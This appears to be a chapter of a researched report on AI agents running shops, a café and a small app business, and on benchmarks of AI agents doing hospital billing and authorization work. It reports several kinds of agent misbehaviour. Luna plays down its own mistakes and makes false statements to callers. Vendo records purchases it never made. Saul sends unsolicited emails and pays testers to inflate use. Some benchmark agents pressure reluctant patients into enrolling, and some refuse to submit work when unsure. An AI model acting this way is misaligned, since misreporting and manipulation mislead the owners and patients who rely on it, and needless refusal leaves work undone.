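Anthropic's second report titled *Project Vend* (2025) covers the months up to December. Anthropic switched Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. The shop added a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Loss-making weeks became rare. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes Anthropic's chart of weekly results as showing heavy losses in April and May and steady profits from October.

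The sums were small. In one message, a second agent that Anthropic had made chief executive praised Claudius for a day's revenue of $408.75. It reported revenue of $2,649.20 so far that quarter, against a target of $15,000, and miscalculated the remaining gap by $64.

### Which change made the difference

Besides changing the model, Anthropic gave Claudius a system for customer records, a stock list that showed what each item had cost, a web browser, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. New instructions made it research a product's price and delivery time before quoting them. The chief executive, Seymour Cash, set sales targets and decided whether to allow discounts, and a third agent, Clothius, designed and sold branded clothing.

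Anthropic ranks the compulsory research and the tools that made it possible among the changes that helped most. It also credits better instructions about discounts, and thinks Clothius helped by letting Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

"Project Vend: Phase two" gives little credit to Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive that supervised the shopkeeping agent, Claudius. After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both give up the whole price of a sale. When Claudius asked permission to treat a customer leniently, Cash agreed about eight times out of nine. The two agents ran on the same underlying model, so they shared many of the same blind spots.

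Project Vend cannot show how much the better model and the better tools each contributed, because Anthropic observed only the old model with the old tools and the new model with the new tools, and kept adjusting the set-up in between. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shop loses $100 a week with the old model and old tools, $40 with only the new model, and $20 with only the new tools, but earns $60 with both. The better model alone is then worth $60 a week and the better tools alone $80, but together they are worth $160 because each makes the other more useful. By the end the project had four machines, which would have been enough to try each combination in turn at every site. The Decoder's conclusion that structure mattered more than intelligence is plausible, but it rests on Anthropic's impression.

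Anthropic's employees also grew tired of tricking Claudius, which would have raised profits even if the agent had stayed the same. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who had not yet lost interest, got the agent in their newsroom to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

Besides stocking the fridge, people were involved in every purchase, because Claudius had no means of paying suppliers. When an employee proposed fixing the price of a large January delivery of onions in advance, both agents supported the idea until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered an employee $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, to guard the fridge. In the second phase, AI agents made most of the shop's decisions, while people approved purchases and stopped some of the agents' mistakes.

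Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said in June 2026 that he doubted people could do much better than AI at running the vending machine. Neither of Anthropic's reports includes a machine run by a person, so nobody can check this. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which quotes Petersson, also describes a trial in which another of his agents, Vendo, bought supplies for a conference. About 25 journalists sent it requests at once. Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and ordered everything the night before the event.

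### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop on Union Street in San Francisco and put an AI agent called Luna in charge. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000, a payment card, internet access and instructions to make a profit. Luna first ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by July was running on a newer model, Claude Fable 5. According to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), it handles banking, email, bookkeeping, purchasing, pricing and staff rotas, and watches the shop through security cameras.

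The AI agent Luna chose the logo and the stock, hired painters for a mural and interviewed the staff. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post it wrote, Luna describes ordering tinned fish and greeting cards and changing shifts without anyone's approval, and turning to a human "Board" when its tools broke. An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, but other accounts agree that Luna places ordinary orders alone. A second system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts Andon Labs when Luna breaks them.

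Luna showed poor judgement about how much to order. Its best-known mistake gave Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) its title. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that Luna also ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet and then put them on sale. The goods had no price tags, so customers had to pick up a telephone and ask Luna for prices. A history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25 cost $48.

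Luna opened the shop without scheduling anyone to work on the first day, according to SFist (2026). It later left three days unstaffed. Axel Backlund, Andon Labs' other founder, told ABC7 New York's *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* that Luna then wrote messages playing down the mistake.

Luna has also made false statements to outsiders. According to Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026), it told callers that it had ordered tea from a particular supplier, although the shop sells no tea. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* reports that Luna also made a false claim about signing a lease, and classes its monitoring of employees as a harm to their rights. An AI system wrote that entry from news reports, so the word "lies" does not establish that Luna meant to deceive, though intent makes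 little difference to a supplier who relies on an order.

### The shop's accounts

Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders called unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. According to etailment, a little over $60,000 of the original $100,000 remained after five months. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and Andon Labs owed Anthropic about the same amount for use of the model.

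These figures imply that about $60,000 left Luna's budget, which is the sum of the $40,000 fall and the $20,000 in sales. The known costs are higher. The wage estimate below assumes two employees working 40 hours a week for 20 weeks at $23 an hour, the middle of the range Spider's Web gives.

| Cost over about five months | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rent, at $7,500 a month | $37,500 |
| Wages, two full-time employees | $36,800 |
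| Use of the AI model | $20,000 |
| Total before stock, painting and fittings | $94,300 |

If the costs in the table are about right, the shop lost about $74,000 before the cost of stock, nearly twice the $40,000 in the headlines. Either Andon Labs pays some of these bills outside Luna's budget or the published figures are very rough.

Luna's own target was also too low. In April it calculated that the shop would break even at about $500 in sales a day, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which cites Bloomberg. On the assumptions above, rent and wages alone come to slightly more than that, before the cost of goods. Actual sales averaged about $130 a day.

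The agent isn't solely to blame for this. Andon Labs chose an expensive street and put a novice in charge of a new shop, which might have failed under a human manager too. A similar shop next door with the same budget and a human manager would have made the result easier to interpret. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for Andon Labs. On that view, the losses are an advertising expense, and Andon Labs would have little reason to close the shop while it keeps attracting news coverage.

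### An AI agent as employer

Luna advertised its jobs online and held about 20 video interviews, each lasting five to 15 minutes, with its own camera off. It rejected physics and computer science students because they had never worked in a shop. It did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. When one applicant said he could not see its face, it replied that it had none. These details come from News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

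The employees are better protected than this suggests, because Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. They earn $22 to $24 an hour and get no health insurance. According to etailment, Luna is polite, grants time off freely and let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning. Andon Labs has had to intervene several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law unless the employees themselves checked that it did.

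In August 2026 several outlets reported that Luna had dismissed an employee. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, sets out what happened:

1. Luna wrote an attendance policy soon after the shop opened.
2. It issued warnings and arranged extra training, but lost track of the policy and took no further action for months.
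3. Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and to assess whether the worker was still suitable.
4. Luna recommended that they part ways.
5. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

People therefore started and finished the process. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. The problem continued with the newer model, Claude Fable 5. In July, an employee who had said they would be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded "no issue".

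An agent this lenient is pleasant to work for but expensive for the owner. Petersson told journalists that more ruthless models had made higher profits in Andon Labs' tests, so an owner who chose a model for its profits might give employees a much less lenient boss.

The shop's human clerk, Felix, doubts that Luna runs the shop. "It's almost like I'm running the store," he told *IEEE Spectrum* in an interview that Slashdot quotes, and he described Luna as an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores its instructions to fetch something from the back because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also keeps mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a dropped coaster and asks him to pick it up. He still calls it a "decent manager". Some of what the shop achieves therefore comes from Felix's judgment about which instructions to ignore.

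### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm on 18 April 2026 and put an agent called Mona in charge, running at first on Google's Gemini. Mona set the menu, ordered supplies, negotiated contracts and hired the staff, who make and serve the coffee. PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) in May, and Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that in the same period the café had sold just over $5,700 worth of goods and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. Early sales are weak evidence of how the café will do once the novelty fades, because a new café with an AI manager can sell a lot of coffee to curious people.

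Mona's ordering mistakes resembled Luna's. It bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and when the staff objected, it suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches because fresh ones were spoiling. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of both mistakes and of the "Hall of Shame" shelf where the baristas display such purchases to customers.

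Mona pays well, but a barista said in Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* that it messages him at all hours of the night, forgets his holiday requests and regularly asks him to pay for supplies out of his own pocket. According to Petersson, the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. He also said that Andon Labs would have stepped in if the pay had been poor, so Mona chose the good salary, but people had checked it.

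By November 2026 the café ran on an OpenAI model and still made no profit, according to Kenh14's Vietnamese report *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"*. The report gives a later opening date than other sources and should be read with some caution. In the summer, Mona had stopped ordering fresh food because the café was throwing away unsold pastries, and kept only a wrapped chocolate ball that does not spoil. Office workers and families who came in for lunch then walked out.

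A hypothetical café buys 40 buns for $1.50 each, sells 30 for $4 each and throws ten away. It makes a $60 profit, even after wasting $15 on the unsold buns. If it stops buying buns, it avoids the waste but loses the $60 profit and the coffee sales that came with the buns. The agents that cut investment in NovaMind, the simulated software company, made the same kind of mistake.

### An app business for 24 hours

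*We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a test in which Bottleneck Labs, an AI start-up, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a live business for a single day. The business was GutCheck, a simple iPhone app with 61 users. The agent, called Saul, had full control of its own computer, an email address, $250 in a bank account and $100 on a virtual card. Bottleneck Labs told it to grow the business as much as possible right away and let it act without approval.

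After 24 hours the app had 66 users and no new revenue. Saul made some good changes to the software, then decided, reasonably, that finding customers mattered more. Bot detection kept it off Reddit and Product Hunt, and login errors kept it from buying ads from Apple and Meta. It then paid a testing service $99.50 for 50 testers and set up the campaign to give them an incentive to buy the app. It also sent unwanted emails to existing users and changed the price six times in the last 12 hours, ending at zero. Saul did nothing for three hours because the web browser had used up the computer's memory and Saul had not noticed.

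Bottleneck Labs' headline gives the loss as $447, but Saul's balance fell by $99.50, from $350 to $250.50, which is exactly the price of the testers. The other $347.50 did not come out of Saul's balance, so Bottleneck Labs must have paid it separately. The model's computing bill is the obvious candidate, since Saul had unlimited use of the model and read 320.7 million tokens, the fragments of text by which such use is billed. This is a guess, but it would put the rate at about $1.08 per million tokens. The $99.50 figure is the better measure of how Saul handled money.

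One day is too short to judge a business, and an instruction to grow "now" encourages the sort of tricks that Saul tried. A person starting with 61 users might not have sold anything by the next day either. Some of the obstacles also came from the set-up, including a faulty card service that Bottleneck Labs had not tested properly. Even so, the result shows a difficulty that the simulations left out, since GPT-5.6 Sol's companies could always buy advertising in them. Saul spent most of its day failing to buy any, and got its app onto a patients' forum only because the man who ran the forum agreed to post it.

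### Start-ups without employees

Some founders now say that their companies have no employees. A *Financial Times* report that The Irish Times republished in 2026 describes several. In one case, Claudio Reiter and Leon Busch have put an agent in charge of building a biotechnology laboratory. The agent buys the instruments and instructs the contractors. Its budget is about $500,000, five times Luna's, but the agent is working from what the founders learned by building two such laboratories themselves, and its project ends when the laboratory is built.

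The most striking example is second-hand. Helena Gagern, who runs an investment fund, told the paper about an unnamed entrepreneur whose company had a drug in animal trials but no employees. She said AI agents had chosen the disease, done the research and designed the trial. Somebody still had to look after the animals, most likely at an outside laboratory. Having no employees may only mean that the company relied on another organisation's workers, as a hospital does when it replaces its cleaners with a cleaning company.

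Two men in London run a start-up with no employees. Each has five screens on which AI agents work day and night. One of the founders finds the pace exhausting, because people have to keep checking the agents' work and giving them new tasks. The agents replace staff the founders would have hired, but the founders still direct the company. This significantly changes how many people a small company needs, but it provides no evidence about whether AI can set a company's course.

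The start-up Skyfall AI plans to test its AI system by buying a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and giving the system control of pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). People would only sign the purchase documents, set up the bank accounts and file the taxes. Skyfall aims to double the business's revenue in six months and to publish the failures along with the successes. The purchase was still a plan on 23 July 2026, so the six months cannot end before late January 2027.

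A firm could meet Skyfall's target of doubling sales and still be worse off. For example, it could raise monthly sales from $40,000 to $80,000 by spending an extra $60,000 a month on advertisements. Profit after all costs, including the AI system's, would be harder to inflate. A growing business might also have doubled its sales anyway, so Skyfall could compare its firm with similar ones that it considered but did not buy.

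The table sorts the cases by who decides, who checks and who does the physical work.

| Business | Who decides | Who checks | Who does the physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop, second phase | AI agents | People, before each purchase | Andon Labs and Anthropic staff |
| Andon Market | AI agent, except on dismissal | Andon Labs, when alerted | Two shop employees |
| Stockholm café | AI agent | Andon Labs, on matters such as pay | Baristas |
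| GutCheck | AI agent | Nobody before it acts | None needed |
| London start-up | Founders set the tasks | Founders | None described |
| Skyfall's plan | AI system | People, for legal duties only | Depends on the firm it buys |

### From two employees to 200

An agent in charge of 200 people could not manage them the way Luna manages two. Luna writes to each employee directly and can see the whole shop through its cameras. With one manager for every eight people, a firm of 200 has about 25 managers between the agent and the workforce. Their reports may be late, wrong or flattering, and the agent would have to work out which. It would also have to notice when a department was doing badly because of its manager. Luna needed a reminder to deal with a simpler problem, a worker who was late three days out of four. Vendo's trouble with 25 simultaneous requests also suggests that an agent could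 struggle in a larger firm, though better software for tracking orders might fix that.

Larger firms also handle far more money. If the average employee costs $60,000 a year, a firm of 200 spends $1 million a month on wages, and Luna's starting budget would cover three days of that. Andon Labs can let its shop lose money for months and treat the losses as part of its research. A firm with a bank loan must make repayments on fixed dates, and a lender who dislikes its accounts can demand changes or refuse to renew the loan. Luna once applied for credit, according to bzh.life, but none of these agents has had to keep a company running while repaying debt.

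None of these agents has handled a serious dispute, such as a claim for unfair dismissal, a strike, or a customer lawsuit. In the one dismissal so far, people took over when a dispute might have begun. No agent has taken a company through a full financial audit either. The Swedish inspection covered only working conditions. A financial auditor would check whether the books match the goods and the bank statements, and would look for entries like Vendo's record of purchases it had not made.

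The office shop has been running the longest, for over a year as of June 2026, and Anthropic replaced the model behind it at least twice in the first nine months. Andon Labs intends to keep upgrading Luna in the same way. These upgrades make sense for the shop, but they mean that no single model has yet had to deal with the results of its own decisions over several years. Andon Market's lease runs until 2029, but if the shop keeps spending at the rate of its first five months, its budget will run out in the spring of 2027.

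## Office work: billing, records, insurance and accounts

In the 200-bed hospital described at the start, about 245 of the 1,470 staff do office work. In the United States, much of that work is getting insurers to pay. Administration costs US healthcare more than $1 trillion a year, according to *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026). *The $1 Trillion Problem AI Still Can’t Yet Solve* (Handler, 2026) puts it at almost 25 cents of every healthcare dollar. One of the slowest procedures is prior authorization, the approval a hospital must get from an insurer before a treatment in order to be paid for it. *BABA-Bench* (2026) cites an estimate that this takes physicians and their staff about 13 hours a week.

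Bedi and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, spent over 100 hours watching hospital staff do this work. They built imitations of a patient-record system, two insurers' websites and a fax service, filled them with made-up patients, and wrote 135 tasks with the help of practising administrators. Together the tasks have 1,698 checks, and an agent completes a task only if it passes every check for that task. In the main test the agents saw only screenshots of the programs. The researchers left out logins and session time-outs, so a real office would be somewhat harder.

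Claude Opus 4.6, using Anthropic's tool for operating a computer, completed 36.3 percent of the tasks, more than any other agent. GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's equivalent tool passed the largest share of the individual checks, 82.8 percent, but completed only 26.7 percent of the tasks.

### One scan, from referral to appeal

When a doctor refers a patient with back pain for a scan, a clerk or an AI agent has to use the referral and the patient's insurance plan to find out whether the plan requires prior authorization, then record the answer. Agents are good at finding information. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 96.5 percent of the checks on this skill.

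If the plan does require authorization, the agent opens the patient's chart, copies the diagnosis and procedure codes, and downloads the doctor's notes. It enters the codes on the insurer's website, attaches the doctor's notes, submits the request, and logs the confirmation in the chart. For a back scan, the insurer may also want evidence that the patient has already tried simpler treatment. Opus 4.6 completed 38.3 percent of the authorization tasks. Agents often found late in a task that they needed a fact from the chart and did not go back for it, or had read the fact earlier but had not recorded it in the file provided for their notes.

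Sometimes the agent should stop. In one task that Handler describes, a doctor has ordered a feeding pump, but the order is invalid because the required face-to-face evaluation is more than six months old. Many agents can read the date but carry on anyway, and some try to fax the incomplete paperwork to the supplier.

Software can now draft the note of a patient's visit from her conversation with the doctor. Vals AI, which tests language models, found that the leading ones reach 85 to 88 percent accuracy on such notes. The doctor still has to read the draft, so it saves time only if finding the errors is quicker than writing the note.

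A coder then translates the note into the standard codes that insurers use to determine payment. Vals AI compared leading models' coding with answers written by certified coders and found that most models scored between 49 and 53 percent, while the best scored 55.92 percent. They did worst on mental health, where the coding rules require more judgement. Coding errors are also easier to miss than errors in the note, which the doctor may notice from having been at the visit. A wrong code looks like any other code until the insurer refuses to pay.

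An approved authorization does not guarantee payment either. *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (2026) examines one set of claims, of which insurers denied about 27 percent. They denied 15.4 percent of claims with an approved authorization and 28.4 percent of the rest. Denial rates also ranged from 5.7 to 28.5 percent between insurers, so a hospital's losses depend heavily on which insurers cover its patients.

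If the insurer refuses to pay for the scan, the agent has to read the refusal code, compare it with the chart, and decide whether to correct the claim, appeal, or write off the money. An appeal needs supporting documents and has a deadline, and *BABA-Bench* points out that an agent cannot take it back after submitting it. Denials and appeals were the hardest part of HealthAdminBench for the best agent, Opus 4.6, which completed 25 percent of those tasks, compared with 73.3 percent of the tasks on ordering medical equipment.

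The table shows how the two best agents did on each kind of check.

| Kind of check | Number | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 419 | 96.5% | 96.1% |
| Moving documents between systems | 149 | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Filling in forms | 292 | 88.9% | 84.9% |
| Writing notes and reasons | 515 | 74.3% | 84.4% |
| Final action, such as submitting | 200 | 70.7% | 66.2% |
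| Clinical reasoning | 123 | 61.3% | 77.0% |

The weaker set-ups struggled with document handling, passing between 44 and 69 percent of the checks on it. Handler names it as one of the biggest trouble spots, but the best two agents had largely mastered it. Most of their failures came from writing, judgement and the final action.

### Why good steps add up to failed tasks

If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. HealthAdminBench has about 12.6 checks per task.

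| Success per step | Success over 12.6 independent steps |
|---|---|
| 82.8% | 9% |
| 90% | 27% |
| 97% | 68% |
| 99% | 88% |
| 99.6% | 95% |

An agent that gets 97 percent of steps right would fail almost a third of its tasks. To complete 95 percent of them, it could make only about one error in 250 steps.

GPT-5.4 got 82.8 percent of its steps right, so this formula predicts that it would complete about 9 percent of the tasks, but it completed 26.7 percent. Differences in task length explain part of the gap. The errors also tended to fall in the same tasks. An agent that makes 200 errors in 100 tasks completes none of them if every task contains two errors, but if all the errors fall in 50 hard tasks, it completes the other 50.

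But correlated errors make second attempts less useful. An agent that completes 68 percent of its tasks would reach 90 percent with one independent retry. HealthRex publishes results for tasks that physicians do in electronic records, with three attempts at each. GPT-5.5 completed 46.3 percent on an average attempt. If its attempts were independent, it would succeed at least once in 85 percent of the tasks and every time in 10 percent. The actual figures were 57.4 and 28 percent, because GPT-5.5 failed again on most of the tasks it had failed once.

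Retrying also requires knowing that the first attempt was wrong and being able to undo it. A hospital can redraft an appeal repeatedly before sending it, but the insurer will hold the hospital to the version it sent.

Checking each step can help more. If a checker corrects half the errors of an agent that gets 97 percent of steps right, the share of correct steps rises to 98.5 percent and the share of whole tasks completed correctly rises from 68 to 83 percent. The checker has to notice errors that the agent misses, and a second copy of the same model may not do so, as Anthropic found in its office shop.

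The other option is to have a person check the agent's work. Suppose a clerk needs 30 minutes to prepare an authorization request by hand and ten minutes to check one prepared by an agent, and has to start again if the agent's version is wrong. If the agent is right 36 percent of the time, the clerk still spends an average of 29 minutes per request, which saves almost no time. At 68 percent, the average falls to about 20 minutes, and at 90 percent to 13. It cannot fall below ten while the clerk checks every request. The example somewhat understates the savings, since many failed requests need only a small correction, but it shows why doubling an agent's success rate may not halve the clerk's work.

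*When Agent Governance Helps* (Johnson and Naimi, 2026) cites an estimate that about 70 percent of effective agent deployments keep people in the loop from the start.

### Newer models and better instructions

The models in Bedi and colleagues' test, published in April 2026, are no longer the newest. Steel.dev, a site that tracks results for AI agents, lists a score of 51.9 percent on HealthAdminBench for both Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic produced those scores with its own version of the test, which allowed one attempt per task and included files explaining each website. The company says the scores are not directly comparable with the original ones. Opus 4.8 graded the written answers, including its own.

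AI models are also still getting better at general computer tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer tasks, up from 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the time per task fell from about 75 minutes to 40. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models it released in September lists computer use and long professional tasks among the areas that improved most. These models would probably do better on hospital paperwork than April's models did, though general computer scores can't show by how much.

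Changing the set-up has had as much effect as changing the model. On Steel.dev's list, the older Opus 4.6 also reached 51.9 percent when it received a labelled description of every button and field instead of a picture of the screen, up from 14.8 percent in the researchers' own basic set-up. Real insurers' websites seldom provide such clean labels. When the researchers gave agents step-by-step instructions for each task, the success rate rose above 90 percent.

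That last result suggests that the agents can carry out most of the steps and that their main problem is not knowing which ones to do. A new clerk has the same problem and learns what to do within a few months. Bedi and colleagues gave a freely available model, Qwen 3.5, similar practice by training it on 100 of the tasks, then tested it on the other 35. It completed 40 percent of them, 23 percentage points more than before training and 14 points more than Opus 4.6. With only 35 tasks in the test, the lead over Opus 4.6 amounts to about five tasks.

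Errors in grading written answers also limit how high an agent can score. A language model graded 521 of the 1,698 checks, or about four per task, and it agreed with human reviewers on 93.3 percent of a sample of 60. If every disagreement had been a correct answer marked wrong, a clerk who made no mistakes would be credited with only about 77 percent of the tasks. Some of the errors probably favoured the agents instead. Bedi and colleagues do not report a score for human clerks, which would have shown how much the grader's errors affect the results.

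### Cases with a rulebook of 1,290 documents

In HealthAdminBench, an agent plays one clerk. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026), also written CHI-Bench, tests longer cases that involve several roles. (This Chen works at Actava AI and is not the Chen of CEO-Bench.) The agent plays each role in turn, such as a nurse who reviews a request and then the medical director who decides it, and cannot reopen a step after handing it on. It works with 20 simulated programs and a handbook of 1,290 documents, written with clinicians and managers at Johns Hopkins Medicine.

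In a third of the 75 cases, the agent works for the hospital and seeks an authorization. In another third it works for the insurer and reviews one, and in the rest it calls patients and plans their care. The best of 30 combinations of model and software, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, completed 28 percent of cases on an average attempt and 18.7 percent on all three attempts. Part of its lead depends on which model grades the work, and its 28 percent fell to 21.8 percent when a different model graded the same work.

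Opus 4.6's errors were much more correlated across repeated attempts in some kinds of work than in others. Of the 25 insurer cases, it completed ten on every attempt, one on a single attempt and 14 on none, so further attempts would have helped very little. In the patient cases, it completed one on every attempt, 11 on some and 13 on none, so trying again helped a good deal. But a hospital cannot redo a phone call to a patient as if the first call had not happened.

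Chen and colleagues sorted 5,886 failed attempts by cause. The agent made a wrong medical or procedural judgement in 35.4 percent of them and never took a required final action in 23.3 percent. It ran out of time, got stuck in a loop or gave up in 15.6 percent, and misread a policy in 13.2 percent. Invented facts, a weakness people often associate with language models, caused only 0.8 percent of the failures.

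In a less common failure, some agents responded to a patient who declined to join a care programme by rewording and widening the offer until the patient said yes. Chen and colleagues counted 337 such failures. A hospital that measured its agent by the number of patients enrolled would count them as successes.

Without the handbook's chapters on procedure, GPT-5.5's success rate in the insurer cases fell from 32 to 17.3 percent. In the hospital cases, however, it did slightly better with neither the procedures nor the medical library than with only one of them. With only part of the rules, it kept checking details and then refused to submit when it was unsure.

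An office clerk has a queue of cases, so Chen and colleagues also gave two agents all 25 cases of one kind in a single session. Average success fell to 3.8 percent. The agents opened most of the cases, did a little on each, and finished few. In the sessions the researchers examined, the median number of cases open at once was 21. Vendo, the agent that bought supplies for a conference, had similar trouble. One simple remedy is to have ordinary software pass an agent one case at a time, as it did in the main test. A person or program then has to set the order and detect when two cases affect each other.

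Newer models and better instructions have also raised these scores. Johnson and Naimi gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of what each authorization case required for completion, drawn from that case's policy and published standards, without using the answer key. With the list, the model's success rate on one attempt was 68 percent, compared with 40 percent with a general procedure and 24 percent with no help. The newer Claude Opus 5 completed 41 of the 75 cases (54.7 percent) with similar lists for two kinds of case and the general procedure for the third.

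That is almost twice the best original score, though it comes from one attempt per case. The lists may also shift some of the work to whoever writes them. If an experienced clerk has to write the list, the clerk has already done the part of the job that the agent found hardest. A hospital can use the method immediately if an agent can write a reliable list for any new case.

The long general procedure did not reliably help weaker models, but a much shorter instruction helped one of them. When Johnson and Naimi told the model to reread every entry to confirm that the system had saved it, the model completed four of 20 cases, up from two. The improvement could be luck, but the check adds almost no work.

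### When the insurer has an agent too

Hospitals that automate their authorization requests will increasingly send them to insurers that automate their reviews. Chen and colleagues simulated this on 23 cases with two copies of GPT-5.5, one working for the hospital and one for the insurer. The hospital's agent completed 30.4 percent of the cases when it worked alone, but the two agents together completed none.

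These cases seem to have stalled because the agents left steps undone, not because the two sides were deadlocked. In 18 cases, the process stopped before the medical director's decision, which is the insurer's part of the work, was complete. Two requests were never sent. Five cases required a phone call between the hospital's doctor and the insurer's, and neither agent asked for one.

A low result was also likely because a case counted only if both sides passed every check. GPT-5.5 completed 32 percent of insurer cases on its own. If the two sides' results were independent, both would succeed in about 10 percent of cases, or two out of 23. Getting none instead of two is weak evidence that the agents hindered each other. The experiment shows that two unreliable agents in a row complete very few cases, as expected from these rates.

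Insurers' own AI could cancel a hospital's savings, and this concern becomes more pressing as agents improve. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 of a hospital's claims a year. Preparing an appeal by hand costs $50, so the hospital appeals only the 200 largest and spends $10,000. An agent then cuts the cost to $5, and the hospital appeals all 1,000 for $5,000. The insurer, which now has five times as many appeals to answer, buys its own agent. This also lowers the cost of refusing claims, and the insurer refuses 2,000. The hospital appeals them all for $10,000, the same amount it spent before it had an agent.

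In that example, the two agents file ten times as many appeals as the clerks did, at the same cost to the hospital, and no patient gets better care. The hospital may still gain if it wins more money from the appeals, but the insurer then loses the same amount. Making payment disputes cheaper saves the country money only if the number of disputes stays roughly the same. As in CEO Arena, this would not show up in the accounts of a single organisation.

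Patients without an agent could end up worse off. *BABA-Bench* notes that people in households earning less than $50,000 are among the least likely to contest a refusal. It tests agents that work for the patient. For example, an agent may have to find out which of two insurance plans will pay for a walker, get a prescription and place the order. The agent needs the patient's permission before it acts, and it can fail by not getting the walker or by getting it improperly.

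### The offices of ordinary companies

Companies outside health care also handle contracts, reports and accounts, and AI models already match professionals on short tasks of this kind. Hundreds of experts helped OpenAI write GDPval, a large set of realistic work tasks from many occupations. According to Epoch AI, by February 2026 GPT-5.2 had matched the experts on these tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably surpassed them, but the effect on the economy was still muted.

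Epoch AI says this is because a benchmark has to run quickly and automatically, which restricts it to tidy tasks with a clear end, while real work is messier. The Epoch AI researcher who tried to automate their own job also asked agents to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which normally takes about two hours. One agent could not copy and paste the whole text. Another copied the main text but made up the footnotes, and at one point held the cursor over the button that would have sent the result to more than ten thousand subscribers.

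The muted economic effect is weaker evidence than it seems, because firms take time to buy software, rewrite procedures and decide which staff they no longer need. A model could be fully able to do a job for a year or two before the statistics changed. The failed article is better evidence, because the agent was given the job and could not do it. But that was one task, judged by one person, and several newer models have since replaced the agents used.

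Legal work has the same gap between success on individual steps and success on whole tasks as hospital billing. A commenter on Hacker News' *System Card* page, which discusses Anthropic's June 2026 system card, quotes its results for Claude Mythos 5 on a set of legal office tasks. The model met 92 percent of the criteria on average but met all of them in only 16.91 percent of the tasks. A lawyer who intends to correct a draft can use one that is 92 percent right, but a firm with no lawyer would send out a flawed document about five times in six.

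Unlike these tasks, bookkeeping carries errors forward, because each month's accounts start from the month before. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 entries a month for a firm of 200 people and gets 99 percent right. After a year the books contain 120 wrong entries. If each is too high or too low by $500 at random, most of the errors cancel out and the total is typically off by about $5,500.

Correlated errors add up rather than cancel out. Suppose the agent records a $3,000 monthly rental of machinery as a purchase, and each month looks up how it recorded the item last time. By December it has overstated the firm's profit by as much as $36,000, with only 12 wrong entries. Comparing the books with the bank statement would not reveal the error, because the dates and amounts of the payments match. Someone has to read the rental contract to find it, and until then the firm will base decisions about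 prices, pay and borrowing on the wrong profit.

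## Medical decisions: diagnosis, treatment and prescribing

Most of the hospital paperwork described in the last section begins when a doctor decides that a patient needs a scan, a device or a drug. That decision has several parts, and an AI system can be good at one and poor at another. Suppose a 70-year-old woman with high blood pressure tells her doctor that she keeps feeling dizzy.

- History: the doctor asks when the dizziness comes on and what she takes, and learns that a colleague put her on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, two months ago.
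- Tests: he measures her blood pressure lying and standing, and orders a blood test.
- Diagnosis: her sodium is low, and he concludes that the diuretic caused it.
- Treatment: he stops the diuretic and prescribes a different drug.
- Follow-up: two weeks later he repeats the blood test and checks her blood pressure again.

An early mistake carries through to the end. If nobody asks the patient about new medicines, an inner-ear problem looks like a reasonable diagnosis, and a second doctor who reads only the notes will probably agree with it.

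### Written cases, actors and real patients

A written case usually includes the history and test results, so it mainly tests diagnosis and the choice of treatment. Actors who play patients are a better test of history-taking, because they reveal a symptom only when asked about it, but they have no illness to treat or follow up. Only studies with real patients can test every step from history-taking to follow-up, but they are the hardest to do because a wrong answer can hurt the patient.

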